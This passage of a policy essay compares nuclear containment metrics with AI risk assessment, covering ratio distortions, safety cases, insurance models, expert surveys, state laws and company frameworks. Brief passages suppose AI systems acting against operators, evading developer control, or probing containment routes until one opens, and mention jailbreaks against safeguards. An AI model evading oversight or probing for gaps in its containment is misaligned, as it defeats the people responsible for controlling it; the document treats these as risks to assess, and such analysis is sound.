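In the second row, the owner has halved the number of accidents without changing the number of releases, yet the ratio has doubled and the plant misses the goal. In the third row, the owner has halved both accidents and releases but gets no credit because the ratio stays the same. The last row is the worst, because the plant has twice as many accidents as before and no fewer releases, but its ratio looks twice as good.

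One advantage of the ratio is that engineers can estimate it without knowing how often accidents happen. Even if their estimate of core damage frequency is ten times too low, they can still be right that the building contains 90% of accidents, provided they have the mix of accidents right. But the ratio measures only how well the building contains accidents, so it is misleading as a measure of how safe the plant is.

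The Commission also asked the staff to consider alternatives that didn't depend on a probability. The staff had suggested one, which requires the containment to remain a reliable, leak-tight barrier for at least 24 hours after core damage begins and to keep preventing an uncontrolled release after that. Preventing easy accidents doesn't shorten the time a containment holds, so this test mostly avoids the distortion. Regulators still use both approaches. Under Regulatory Guide 1.174, applicants with new designs use the ratio alongside core damage frequency and large release frequency until they first load fuel, and then use only the two standard frequencies. Their containments should also meet the 24-hour objective in the more likely severe accidents.

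### A reasonable balance

A plant can satisfy the numerical guidelines while depending almost entirely on prevention. Suppose its calculated core damage frequency is only 0.5 accidents per million reactor-years. Removing the containment could then increase large early releases by at most 0.5 per million reactor-years. That increase falls in the middle row of the guidelines, so the NRC could consider a request to remove the containment if it looked only at the numbers.

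The NRC has a separate rule to stop this. It divides a plant's protection into four layers:

- a robust design that keeps hazards from starting an accident;
- systems that prevent core damage if an accident starts;
- containment of radioactive material if the core is damaged;
- protection of the public from any release, for example by building plants away from cities and planning evacuations.

A change has to preserve a "reasonable balance" among these layers. The layers don't have to be equally strong, but no change should significantly weaken any of them. The NRC doesn't accept a risk calculation alone as evidence that a plant meets this condition, so owners also have to make traditional engineering arguments for each layer.

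The stated reason is that some failure mechanisms are unknown, so a calculation can't include them. Analysts can put a range around a pump's failure rate, but Callan calls incompleteness "impossible to deal with statistically" because it concerns contributors to risk that nobody has analysed.

Adding unknown causes to the plant above shows how much this might matter. Suppose they produce another 20 core-damage accidents per million reactor-years, and that the building would contain 90% of all accidents, known and unknown. The building would then prevent 18.45 releases per million reactor-years, but the owner's calculation would include only 0.45 of them, about 2% of the benefit. The calculation would also miss part of the benefit of a preventive measure that happened to work against unknown causes, but preventive systems often target a particular failure. A building that holds in whatever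 escapes from the core is useful even if nobody foresaw the cause of the damage.

This argument depends on the building working in accidents that nobody predicted, but some accidents defeat several barriers at once. If a tube breaks in a steam generator, for example, radioactive material may bypass the containment. The NRC therefore asks owners to check that a change doesn't create a common cause of failure or make one barrier depend on another, though it accepts that complete independence may be impossible. It also tells them not to rely too heavily on procedures and training in place of engineered features.

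A reasonable objection is that if the calculation is nearly complete, the balance rule makes owners maintain protection that does very little, using money they could have spent better elsewhere. The rule also doesn't specify how good each layer should be, so regulators can use it to block a change that weakens containment but not to decide whether the next million dollars should go to containment or prevention.

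The same dispute came up when the NRC wrote Part 53, its new rules for advanced reactors. The rules prohibit a safety analysis from relying on a single design feature, human action or procedure, "no matter how robust", to deal with the range of events outside the standard design-basis accidents. Some commenters wanted this prohibition removed because it applies even if an applicant has already dealt with the uncertainty. The NRC (2026) kept it and replied that it gives applicants more flexibility than the older requirement that each safety system survive any single failure. The Breakthrough Institute's *Part 53*, an analysis from a US think tank, still criticises the approach as partly deterministic, meaning that it imposes fixed requirements where a risk calculation could be used instead.

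In September 2026, the NRC proposed a broad overhaul of US nuclear rules that would make more use of risk calculations (gHale, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, 2026). Another NRC proposal would let owners use calculated risks to show that a change increases the frequency of an accident no more than minimally. If regulators rely more on these calculations, what the calculations leave out will matter more.

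### Severity in other engineering standards

Other industries differ on whether a safeguard can lower the severity of a hazard or only its probability. Under MIL-STD-882E, the US military's standard for system safety, engineers give each hazard a severity category and a probability level, and a design change or safety device can reduce either one. But the highest category, "catastrophic", starts at a single death or a loss of $10 million. A safeguard lowers the severity rating only if it moves the outcome into a lower category, so Measure B would save 5.495 million lives in the worst incident without changing the rating.

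Chemical companies often use layer of protection analysis, which usually keeps the severity of a scenario fixed and gives safeguards credit for making it less frequent. If a storage tank leaks once in 1,000 years and the wall around it fails to contain the spill one time in 100, a spill spreads across the site once in 100,000 years. The wall gets full credit as a reduction in the probability of that scenario. The analyst treats a spill that stays inside the wall as a separate, milder scenario. The method works as long as the analyst includes this milder scenario, which still happens about once in 1,000 years.

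### What carries over to AI

Reporting two frequencies would work for AI. An assessor could estimate how often AI systems cause serious incidents and, separately, how often those incidents become very large. Readers could then see whether a low estimate for large incidents comes from good prevention or from good containment. The assessor would still need to estimate total harm to give measure B any credit.

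The warning about ratios also applies to AI safety measures. Suppose a company's monitoring software catches 90 of 100 harmful actions by its AI agents. The company then trains the agents not to take 50 of the actions that the software would have caught. The catch rate falls from 90% to 80%, even though the same 10 harmful actions get through. A company that wanted to protect its catch rate would have a reason to skip the training.

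The case for balance is probably stronger for AI than for reactors. The NRC insists on several layers because it expects to have missed some failure mechanisms, even after decades of experience with reactors. AI has a shorter record and its systems change faster, so unknown failures probably make up a larger share of the risk.

The nuclear figures, such as the ratio of 0.1 and the limit of 10 releases per million reactor-years, have no obvious AI equivalent. Engineers can calculate the pressure that steam would put on a containment wall, and they have long records of how often pumps and valves fail. They can use both to estimate the likelihood of core damage, even though it is rare. No comparable theory predicts how an AI system will behave with a new set of tools, and the incident record from last year's models may be a poor guide to this year's.

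Nearly all of the worst nuclear accidents pass through core damage, so regulators can count core damage events and put a barrier after them. AI catastrophes could start with a stolen model, a criminal's request or a system acting against its operators, and a barrier that contains one of these might do nothing about the others. This makes it harder to define an AI equivalent of core damage frequency.

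The largest difference between nuclear and AI containment is that an AI system, or a person misusing it, may try to get past the barrier. Suppose 10% of the routes out of a containment system are open. If accidents take routes at random, the system contains 90% of them, but an adversary who can test the routes one by one will almost always find an open one. Molten fuel doesn't search for the weakest part of a wall, so an engineer can estimate how often the wall fails without accounting for an adversary.

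The hazards that the NRC lists for its reactor risk assessments are mostly equipment failures, fires, floods, earthquakes and high winds. It deals with attackers mainly through separate security rules. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* objects to a proposal that would no longer require guards to prevent some attacks that could release more radioactive material than the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. For AI, assessors can't treat attackers separately, because the probability that containment fails has to come from tests in which capable people or AI systems try to break it. That probability may rise as attackers improve.

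## How do AI risk models and expert surveys record damage limits?

AI has no agreed equivalent of core damage frequency, so assessors either model how harm could happen or ask experts to estimate the risk directly. A measure that limits damage can get credit only if it changes a quantity in the model or an expert's answer to a survey question.

The engineering tools that Touzet and colleagues adapt for AI cover different parts of the path from danger to harm. A fault tree traces an unwanted event back to its causes, like the left side of a bow-tie diagram, so it leaves out measures that limit damage after the event, such as a vaccine or a backup generator. An event tree works forwards from the event, like the right side, to a set of outcomes, each with its own probability and damage.

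In the running example, a small event tree, measure A changes the probability at the root and measure B changes the damage at the end of one branch. An analyst who draws only a fault tree gives measure B no credit, whatever numbers they then estimate.

### Damage as a separate factor

The simplest way to include damage is to multiply by it. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, do this for a hypothetical company that wants to release an AI assistant. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Here the company has to show that its assistant adds less than some fixed amount of expected harm by helping novices, meaning people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, to carry out one kind of attack. The expected harm per year is

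$$R = a\,D\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt$$

where *a* is the expected number of attempts, *D* is the expected damage from a successful one, *f*(*t*) describes how much time novices are willing to spend, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after spending time *t*. The integral is the average chance of success, so the formula multiplies attempts by damage by chance of success.

The company's safeguards lower the chance of success by making attacks take longer. The company measures this delay by timing hired testers as they try to get the assistant to answer a set of harmful requests. Suppose a novice with an unprotected assistant would need 100 hours to reach a given chance of success, and getting around the safeguards takes another 200. The novice now needs 300 hours, and fewer people are willing to spend that long.

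Clymer and colleagues leave society's own defences out of their example but explain that such defences would lower either *D* or the chance of success. Because *R* is an expected loss, measures A and B get equal credit.

But the company doesn't have to keep *R* itself below the threshold. It has to limit the "uplift", which is *R* with the safeguarded assistant minus *R* with no assistant at all. Suppose there are 10 attempts a year, a successful one kills 1 million people, and the chance of success is 0.1% without the assistant and 0.3% with it:

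| | Expected deaths per year without the assistant | Expected deaths per year with the assistant | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10,000 | 30,000 | 20,000 |
| Better safeguards cut 0.3% to 0.2% | 10,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Vaccines halve the deaths per attack | 5,000 | 15,000 | 10,000 |

Both measures halve the uplift, but the vaccines save 5,000 more lives a year because they also protect people in attacks that would have happened without the assistant. An estimate of how much harm one product adds can reasonably leave those lives out, but a government choosing between the two measures should count them.

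The model also counts one kind of incident response as prevention. The company promises to repair its safeguards or restrict access within a month of learning that the risk is heading for the threshold. In one simulation, all the safeguards suddenly fail, but the risk takes three months to cross the threshold because novices need a long time to complete an attack. A one-month response is therefore fast enough, and the model records it as lowering the chance of a successful attack. If the central event were the failure of the safeguards instead of the attack, the same response would count as damage limitation. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a month would be too slow for attacks that need only a few days.

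One weakness is that *D* is a single average. The model also assumes that the assistant affects risk only through the time an attack takes. If the assistant helped someone make a deadlier weapon in the same time, the calculated risk would not change. Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

### Borrowing from insurers

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, start from a standard insurance model, the compound Poisson process. The total loss up to time *t* is

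$$X(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{N(t)} Z_i$$

where *N*(*t*) is the random number of catastrophes and *Zᵢ* is the loss from each one. If catastrophes happen at an average rate λ and the average loss is ξ, the expected total is λξ*t*. A preventive measure lowers λ and a damage-limiting measure lowers ξ. Carpenter and colleagues define mitigation as minimising the expected loss given that the event happens, which is narrower than the standard usage because it leaves out prevention.

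Nobody can estimate λ and ξ from past AI catastrophes, so Carpenter and colleagues propose estimating them from invented ones:

1. An agency writes a detailed story about one catastrophe.
2. Insurance underwriters estimate its probability and the loss it would cause.
3. Meanwhile, the underwriters update their estimates for any events that really happen.
4. The agency combines the estimates for imagined and real events.
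5. It publishes the story and the new estimates, and then writes another story.

The idea comes from a US government exercise in which insurers had to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb in Atlanta. The instructions gave the street corner, the amounts of explosive and radioactive material, and the wind direction.

This level of detail is useful for valuing damage-limiting measures. In one of the AI stories, an attacker spreads a nerve agent in subway cars, and 5,000 people ride in those cars in the two hours before the system shuts down. An underwriter could move the shutdown an hour earlier and re-estimate the loss without changing the probability of the attack. A story that said only "a chemical attack on a large city" would have no shutdown time to change.

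The agency publishes the rate and the average loss separately, so readers can see which of them a measure affects, but they still can't see the tail of the loss distribution. In this model the variance of the total loss is λ*t* times the average of *Z*². Measure B therefore reduces the variance much more than measure A does, as on the squared harm scale, even though λξ is the same for both.

The simple version of the model also assumes that losses from different events are independent. This assumption fits stockpiles poorly, because a country that uses up its antiviral drugs in one epidemic has none left for the next.

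Scenarios that nobody has imagined are a further problem. Carpenter and colleagues consider an analyst who relies on the historical record and notices each imagined risk only with probability π. On average, this analyst underestimates the expected loss from such a risk by

$$(1-\pi)\,\lambda\,\xi$$

Suppose π is 20% and the expected loss from a risk is $10 billion a year. The analyst misses $8 billion of that loss. A measure that halves the damage would have a benefit of $5 billion a year, and the analyst would miss $4 billion of it. More stories would reduce this error, but the underwriters would still be guessing at losses they can't check against a real event.

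### Bands instead of numbers

Some assessors avoid exact numbers because they think the evidence is too weak. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) propose a method based on the risk assessments used for spacecraft and nuclear plants. Assessors first look for hazards by examining an AI system's capabilities, knowledge and what it can access. They then trace how each hazard could lead to harm in society, put the likelihood and severity of each scenario into broad bands, and record their evidence and assumptions. A workbook combines the results into a report card.

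An assessor can account for damage-limiting measures in two places in this method. The pathways include how harm spreads through connected systems such as power and finance, so the assessor can record a barrier that stops the spread. The assessor can also choose a lower severity band if a measure reduces the final harm. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend coarse bands, such as orders of magnitude, because there is little or no historical data for calculating exact probabilities.

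Coarse severity bands are good for sorting risks but much worse for comparing measures. Suppose one band runs from 1 million to 10 million deaths and the next from 10 million to 100 million. Measure B cuts the worst death toll by about 55%. That would reduce a toll of 12 million to 5.4 million, which is one band lower, but a toll of 8 million would fall to 3.6 million and stay in the same band.

If the starting toll is equally likely to be anywhere in its band on a logarithmic scale, a measure that halves the toll moves it to a lower band only about 30% of the time. The measure then gets the same credit as one that divides the toll by ten, and otherwise it gets none.

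Likelihood bands have the same effect on preventive measures, so bands favour single large improvements over many small ones, rather than prevention as such. Ten measures that each cut the death toll by 20% would together cut it by 89%, close to a tenfold band. An assessor who scored them one at a time would probably give most of them no credit. This matters for resilience, which often consists of many modest improvements to hospitals, power supplies and food stores. Assessors can avoid most of the problem by scoring such measures together.

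### A survey of 272 experts

Surveys often use bands too. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see the group's anonymous answers in between, so they can revise their own. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran a three-round study with 272 experts from 37 countries in late 2025. It covered 24 risks, from fraud to AI systems with dangerous capabilities. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

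For each risk, the experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm that AI might cause by 2030. The researchers defined the levels for ten kinds of harm, including these two:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None to minor injuries | Less than $10,000 |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
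| 4. Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

The experts did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments take no additional measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address them.

The experts expected these efforts to help with every risk. Their average severity ratings fell by 0.36 to 0.53 points on the five-point scale. Their estimated chance of catastrophic harm fell from 21.5% to 12% for dangerous capabilities, from 21% to 12% for weapons and cyberattacks, and from 16.6% to 7% for competitive dynamics, meaning a race between AI developers or countries. But for all 24 risks, the estimated chance of catastrophe stayed at 5% or more.

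These percentages are probably somewhat high. Saeri and colleagues note that people who volunteer for surveys about AI risk may be unusually worried about it, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than successful forecasters do. The percentages are also not probabilities of mass death, since an expert could call an outcome catastrophic because of a $100 billion loss or the global collapse of democracy.

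We can't tell how much of the improvement came from limiting damage. Saeri and colleagues described the second scenario briefly because they worried that details, such as a percentage of GDP, would influence the answers. They acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies. One might have pictured better-trained models and another stronger hospitals. Some comments suggest that experts were thinking of prevention, since those who explained why AI developers should take responsibility argued that preventive, centralised measures work best.

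Even the complete set of answers couldn't be used to distinguish measures that limit damage from measures that make harm less likely. Suppose an expert moves 10 points from "catastrophic" (level 5) to "negligible" (level 1). The expert may believe that mitigation would prevent some catastrophes altogether, or that it would make harm at every level less severe, moving 10 points from level 5 to level 4, 10 from level 4 to level 3, and so on. Both beliefs produce the same final answer and lower average severity by 0.4 levels. A fall in "mean severity" may therefore reflect less likely harm rather than less severe harm.

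### What the five-point scale would do to measures A and B

We can score the running example on deaths alone. No incident is level 1, the small and large incidents are both level 4, and the worst incident is level 5. The average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.099 × 4 + 0.001 × 5, or 1.301. The table compares measures A and B with two others:

| Measure | Expected deaths prevented | Fall in mean severity | Fall in the chance of level 5 |
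|---|---|---|---|
| Measure A | 5,495 | 0.1505 | 0.05 percentage points |
| Measure B | 5,495 | 0 | 0 |
| Cut the worst death toll to 900,000 | 9,100 | 0.001 | 0.1 percentage points |
| Prevent half of the small incidents | 45 | 0.135 | 0 |

Measure B gets no credit because 4.505 million and 10 million deaths are both level 5. Cutting the worst toll to 900,000 gets credit for reducing the chance of a catastrophe to zero, but on mean severity it scores far below a measure that prevents only 45 expected deaths.

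This happens because the average treats every step on the scale as equally large, while the steps in financial loss are very unequal. If a measure moves 10 percentage points from level 2 to level 1, it saves at most $100,000 on average. If it moves 10 points from level 5 to level 4, it saves at least $9 billion. Mean severity falls by 0.1 in both cases. Each level of financial loss is roughly 100 times the one before, so averaging the levels is a bit like averaging the logarithm of the loss. In the terms used for attitudes to catastrophe, this scale is strongly catastrophe-accepting, and it is hard to see why a government would want one.

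A scale that covers ten kinds of harm can also hide damage limitation. Suppose better hospitals cut the deaths in an epidemic from 3 million to 500,000, but the epidemic still costs more than $100 billion. An expert who thinks that any one kind of harm is enough for level 5 would leave the rating at 5. The financial scale also has a gap, so a loss of $50 billion falls between levels 4 and 5. The researchers created the gap when they raised the threshold for a catastrophe from $10 billion, because some existing risks cost more than that each year.

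The study can still show which risks worry experts most, which is what Saeri and colleagues wanted to find out. They didn't ask which measures would work. Readers choosing between measures should use the five probabilities for each risk rather than the average, although even those can't show a benefit like measure B's.

### Forecasts with one damage threshold

Forecasters often ask about one precisely defined event instead. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a study by Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), did this for large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. The researchers asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters for the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They also asked how the chance would change under different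 conditions. These are the median expert's answers:

| Condition | Chance in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

Under the safeguards, AI companies would keep their most capable models private and protect them against jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's refusals). Major economies would also require makers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders. The median expert estimated that these steps would reverse 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI had added.

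Most participants didn't expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. The higher forecast of 1.5% therefore applies, though this doesn't show that it is right.

A single threshold is useful because everyone forecasts the same event, and a lower forecast always means that the event has become less likely. But the study's safeguards are all preventive, and the question would have been a poor way to test any other kind. A fixed threshold only registers reductions that cross it, so vaccines that cut the deaths in an epidemic from 5 million to 200,000 would get no credit, while vaccines that cut them from 150,000 to 90,000 would get full credit.

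The forecasts also don't show how many lives the safeguards would save. If the average epidemic above the threshold kills 200,000 people, lowering the chance from 1.25% to 0.4% saves an expected 1,700 lives a year. If it kills 2.5 million, the same reduction saves 21,250. A government therefore can't use the study to decide whether to spend its next million dollars on screening DNA orders or on vaccines.

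### Several thresholds, or a whole range

Surveys can record damage limits better if they ask about more than one level of damage. An earlier forecasting tournament asked about biological risks at several levels, and *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* compares the answers of biorisk experts with those of superforecasters, people with an excellent forecasting record. The experts predicted more bioweapons attacks with at least 1,000 deaths than the superforecasters did, but fewer with at least 100,000. The experts seem to have thought that a smaller share of the attacks that kill 1,000 people would go on to kill 100,000, so a measure that stops this growth would be worth less under their forecasts than under the superforecasters'.

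The two groups also disagreed about the most extreme outcomes. The median superforecaster put the chance of a global catastrophe from an engineered pathogen at 0.8% and the chance of extinction from one at 0.01%. The median expert's figures were 3% and 1%. Dividing each group's median for extinction by its median for catastrophe is only a rough guide, but it suggests that superforecasters expected about 1 in 80 of these catastrophes to end in extinction, while experts expected 1 in 3. A survey with questions only about catastrophes would have missed most of this disagreement.

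Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, comes closer to a full account of the possible losses. The model covers attacks by individuals or very small groups and has six parameters:

- the number of people with a given level of training;
- the share of them who could make a virus in a laboratory;
- the share whom the authorities would catch or stop;
- the share who would try in a given year;
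- the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic, about 20%;
- the number of deaths if it does, about 2.5 million, with a 90% range of 100,000 to 10 million.

Righetti estimates that if AI could coach people through both the laboratory work and the planning of an attack, the annual chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected annual deaths from 2,000 to 14,000. These are central estimates from simulations, so they don't exactly equal the product of the parameters above.

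Damage-limiting measures have two clear places in this model. Early detection and quarantine could lower the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic, and vaccines could lower the number of deaths if it does. Halving either the chance or the number of deaths would cut expected deaths from 14,000 to 7,000. It helps that Righetti reports the chance of an epidemic as well as expected deaths, because vaccines would change only expected deaths.

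Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the estimates and gave their own. For the scenario with AI coaching, their median estimate of expected deaths was 8,000 a year, with a 90% range of 550 to 250,000. The range describes uncertainty about the expected number of deaths, not the distribution of actual losses. The reviewers put the chance of an epidemic at about 0.6% a year, so in more than 99 years out of 100 the actual number of deaths would be zero. Someone who read the range as an exceedance curve would wrongly conclude that such attacks kill at least 550 people in 95% of years.

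We can roughly estimate one point on the real curve from Righetti's separate parameters. If the range for deaths describes how much epidemics could differ, 5% of them would kill more than 10 million people. With a 1.0% chance of an epidemic each year, the annual chance of one that deadly is about 1 in 2,000. A measure that capped every epidemic at 10 million deaths would remove this risk without making an epidemic less likely. Its effect on expected deaths depends on how far the worst 5% would exceed 10 million, which a 90% range doesn't show.

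## What credit do laws and company frameworks give?

Forecasters can ask about several levels of damage, but lawmakers have to settle on a definition, and three US states have chosen a single damage threshold for catastrophic AI risk. AI companies mostly set their limits by what a model can do rather than by how much harm would follow. Measure B scores badly under both the state thresholds and the company limits.

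### The EU's definition and its code

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, defines risk as a combination of how likely harm is and how severe it would be (European Commission, *Article 3*). The definition doesn't specify how to combine the two, so it can't rank measures A and B on its own.

The Act also requires AI systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants, to have an acceptable level of remaining risk, both for each hazard and for the system as a whole (quoted in Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*).

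Models that can do many kinds of task, such as those behind chatbots, fall under separate rules. Developers of the most advanced ones can comply by following the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice that independent experts drafted. A company that signs the code estimates the probability and severity of harm for each major risk. It may give the estimate as a range of probabilities paired with a range of damage in euros. This format would show the benefit of measure B if the ranges were narrow enough.

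The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable, and that decision may not account for severity. Under the code, a company must set tiers based on a model's capabilities and can choose to add risk estimates. A vaccine stockpile doesn't change what a model can do, so it can't move the model to a lower tier. Training the model to refuse dangerous requests may not lower its tier either, because evaluators try to elicit everything the model can do. But the company must also describe the safeguards required at each tier, and the code's examples include refusals.

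Most of those examples act on the model or on who can use it, but one is offering tools that other people can use to reduce the risk. A company that gave hospitals software for detecting outbreaks could probably count the software under that example.

The code also covers residual risk, the risk that remains with safeguards in place. The company has to compare this to the risk from the model at full capability, and to leave a safety margin in case the safeguards fail. If the residual risk isn't acceptable, the company has to add safeguards and assess the model again before going ahead. Each company chooses its own acceptable level, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the company has to choose in advance, so it can't relax its standard just before a release.

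Measures outside the company can affect the estimate too. The code's list of risk sources includes the vulnerability of the affected environment and the balance between offence and defence. A company could therefore factor in a country's vaccine stockpile when estimating severity, though the code has no rule for how much credit to take.

### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California enacted SB 53, its law on the most advanced AI models, in September 2025. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, takes effect the same day, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

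All three states use nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk. In AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the California law, it means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will play a significant part in "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people" or in more than $1 billion of property damage. The harm has to come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

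- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act such as murder or theft if a person had done it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The same definition appears in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that aligned New York's law with California's. It also appears in a pre-signature version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the signed law as closely following the other two states' definitions and thresholds.

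The figure of 50 was a drafting choice. A California State Assembly analysis from July 2025 gives the bill's threshold as more than 100 people, and another from September gives it as more than 50, so an incident with 75 casualties would count as catastrophic only under the later version.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that describes how they identify dangerous capabilities, which safeguards they apply, and how they review, before releasing a model, whether those safeguards are adequate. The review covers the risk that remains after safeguards, but the laws set no limit on that risk. They require each company to follow its own framework. From 2028, Illinois also requires a yearly independent audit of whether the company complies with the law, but the auditor does not assess whether the remaining risk is low enough.

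Beyond the threshold, severity matters little. New York officials may consider an incident's severity when deciding whether to pass a report of it to other agencies. The laws don't require companies to consider hospitals or vaccine stockpiles, but the definition depends on how many people are killed or seriously injured, no matter who keeps that number down. A scenario in which good hospitals kept it to 50 would fall outside the definition if property damage also stayed below the threshold.

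The laws also require incident reporting, which can limit damage. A developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours of discovering an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and the authority may still be able to protect people.

### What companies count

Anthropic published the first company framework for catastrophic AI risk in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues found that companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind seemed to consider both harms and benefits to society. But they didn't appear to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept. Where they had set thresholds for releasing a model, they based them on its capabilities.

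*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) cites an example from OpenAI's April 2025 framework, which has a risk category for AI systems that can replicate and adapt on their own. This category describes an ability, and the resulting harm could be anything from a nuisance to a disaster.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 reserves "catastrophic risk" for the most severe potential harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic addresses the legal definitions in separate documents. An incident that killed 1,000 people would count as catastrophic under California law but probably not under this policy.

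The policy's recommendations for the whole industry are mostly about probability. For example, a developer should make a strong argument that its AI won't make individuals and small teams "significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm" with known types of chemical or biological weapon. For new types, the policy covers weapons that could do harm comparable to or greater than that of COVID-19. Measure B might get credit here, but people could disagree about whether 4.505 million deaths are comparable to COVID-19.

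Anthropic plans some damage limitation. If its models could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind, Anthropic would write recommendations for early detection and response and share them with policymakers. For AI systems that might sabotage a company from within, it recommends internal barriers that restrict what they can reach. Its published Risk Reports assess the overall level of risk with safeguards taken into account, which amounts to residual risk.

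Earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic to reducing its own models' risk to an acceptable level regardless of what other developers did. The current version puts more emphasis on the total risk from all developers. Public resilience is more valuable by that measure, because a vaccine works no matter which company's model an attacker used.

| | Is severity named? | Damage threshold | Residual risk | Measures outside the company |
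|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Yes | None | Each company sets its own acceptable level | Companies may count them |
| California, New York, Illinois | Mainly through the threshold | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion | Companies review their safeguards, with no legal limit | Not mentioned, but they can reduce casualties |
| Anthropic | Yes, in general terms | No general figure | Assessed in Risk Reports | Plans to advise policymakers |

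### The cliff at 50

A fixed threshold turns some cuts in severity into cuts in probability and ignores the rest. California's figures show how abrupt this can be. Suppose that an incident causes no serious injuries among the survivors and less than $1 billion of property damage:

| Deaths without the measure | Deaths with the measure | Lives saved | Still catastrophic in California? |
|---|---|---|---|
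| 10,000 | 51 | 9,949 | Yes |
| 51 | 50 | 1 | No |
| 10,000 | 50 | 9,950 | No |

An assessor who counted only catastrophes would give no credit for reducing deaths from 10,000 to 51, but full credit for reducing them from 51 to 50. The law also counts deaths and serious injuries together, so if better hospitals turned 10,000 deaths into 10,000 serious injuries, the incident would still be a catastrophe. And because the harm has to come from a single incident, 100 separate incidents that each killed 40 people would not count as a catastrophe, even though 4,000 people would die.

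In the running example, even the small incident kills 1,000 people, so every incident is far above the threshold. Measure A cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 10% to 5%, while measure B leaves it at 10%. A much stronger version of measure B that capped every incident at 1,000 deaths would prevent 99% of expected deaths but still leave that chance at 10%.

The cliff matters less for measures that work on incidents of every size. Suppose each incident kills at least one person and at most 8 billion, and death tolls follow a power law with an exponent of 1.05. Halving every death toll would cut the chance of more than 50 deaths by about 52%, close to the 50% of lives saved. Capping death tolls at 100,000 would prevent about a third of expected deaths but wouldn't change the chance of more than 50 deaths. With a threshold this low, damage limitation gets credit for shrinking modest incidents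 but not for stopping enormous ones from getting worse.

How much harm this does depends on what people use the definition for. In California, a company's main duties depend on its revenue and on how much computing power it used to train its models, so it can't escape them by bringing one scenario down to 50 casualties. The definition mostly determines which scenarios the company's framework has to cover, and a low threshold suits that purpose because it includes everything worse. The definition becomes a problem when an assessor uses it to estimate the probability of a catastrophe and treats the result as a score for safety measures.

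### Why lawmakers like a fixed line

A casualty threshold is easy to enforce because officials can count the dead and injured after an incident, whereas they can't check an expected loss against a single event. Developers must also report critical safety incidents quickly, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, which leaves little time to argue about how to score severity. The three laws also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and that rule would be hard to apply if each company could define the term itself.

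A fixed threshold is also hard to argue away. If the law let companies weigh severity on a sliding scale, a company that wanted to release a risky model could assume faster vaccines or better hospitals until its score looked acceptable, and officials would struggle to prove it wrong. Koessler and colleagues argue more generally that setting limits on risk in advance helps prevent motivated reasoning about what is acceptable, but they warn that such limits may tempt companies to produce artificially low estimates. Counting casualties after the event avoids that problem, but it comes too late to inform the decision to release the model.

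A rule can have several thresholds and still be clear. The EU code gives companies two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days to report a death, and 15 days to report serious harm to a person's health. Officials can apply these deadlines without a complicated model, and companies must report some of the worst harms soonest.

### Limits on likelihood and severity together

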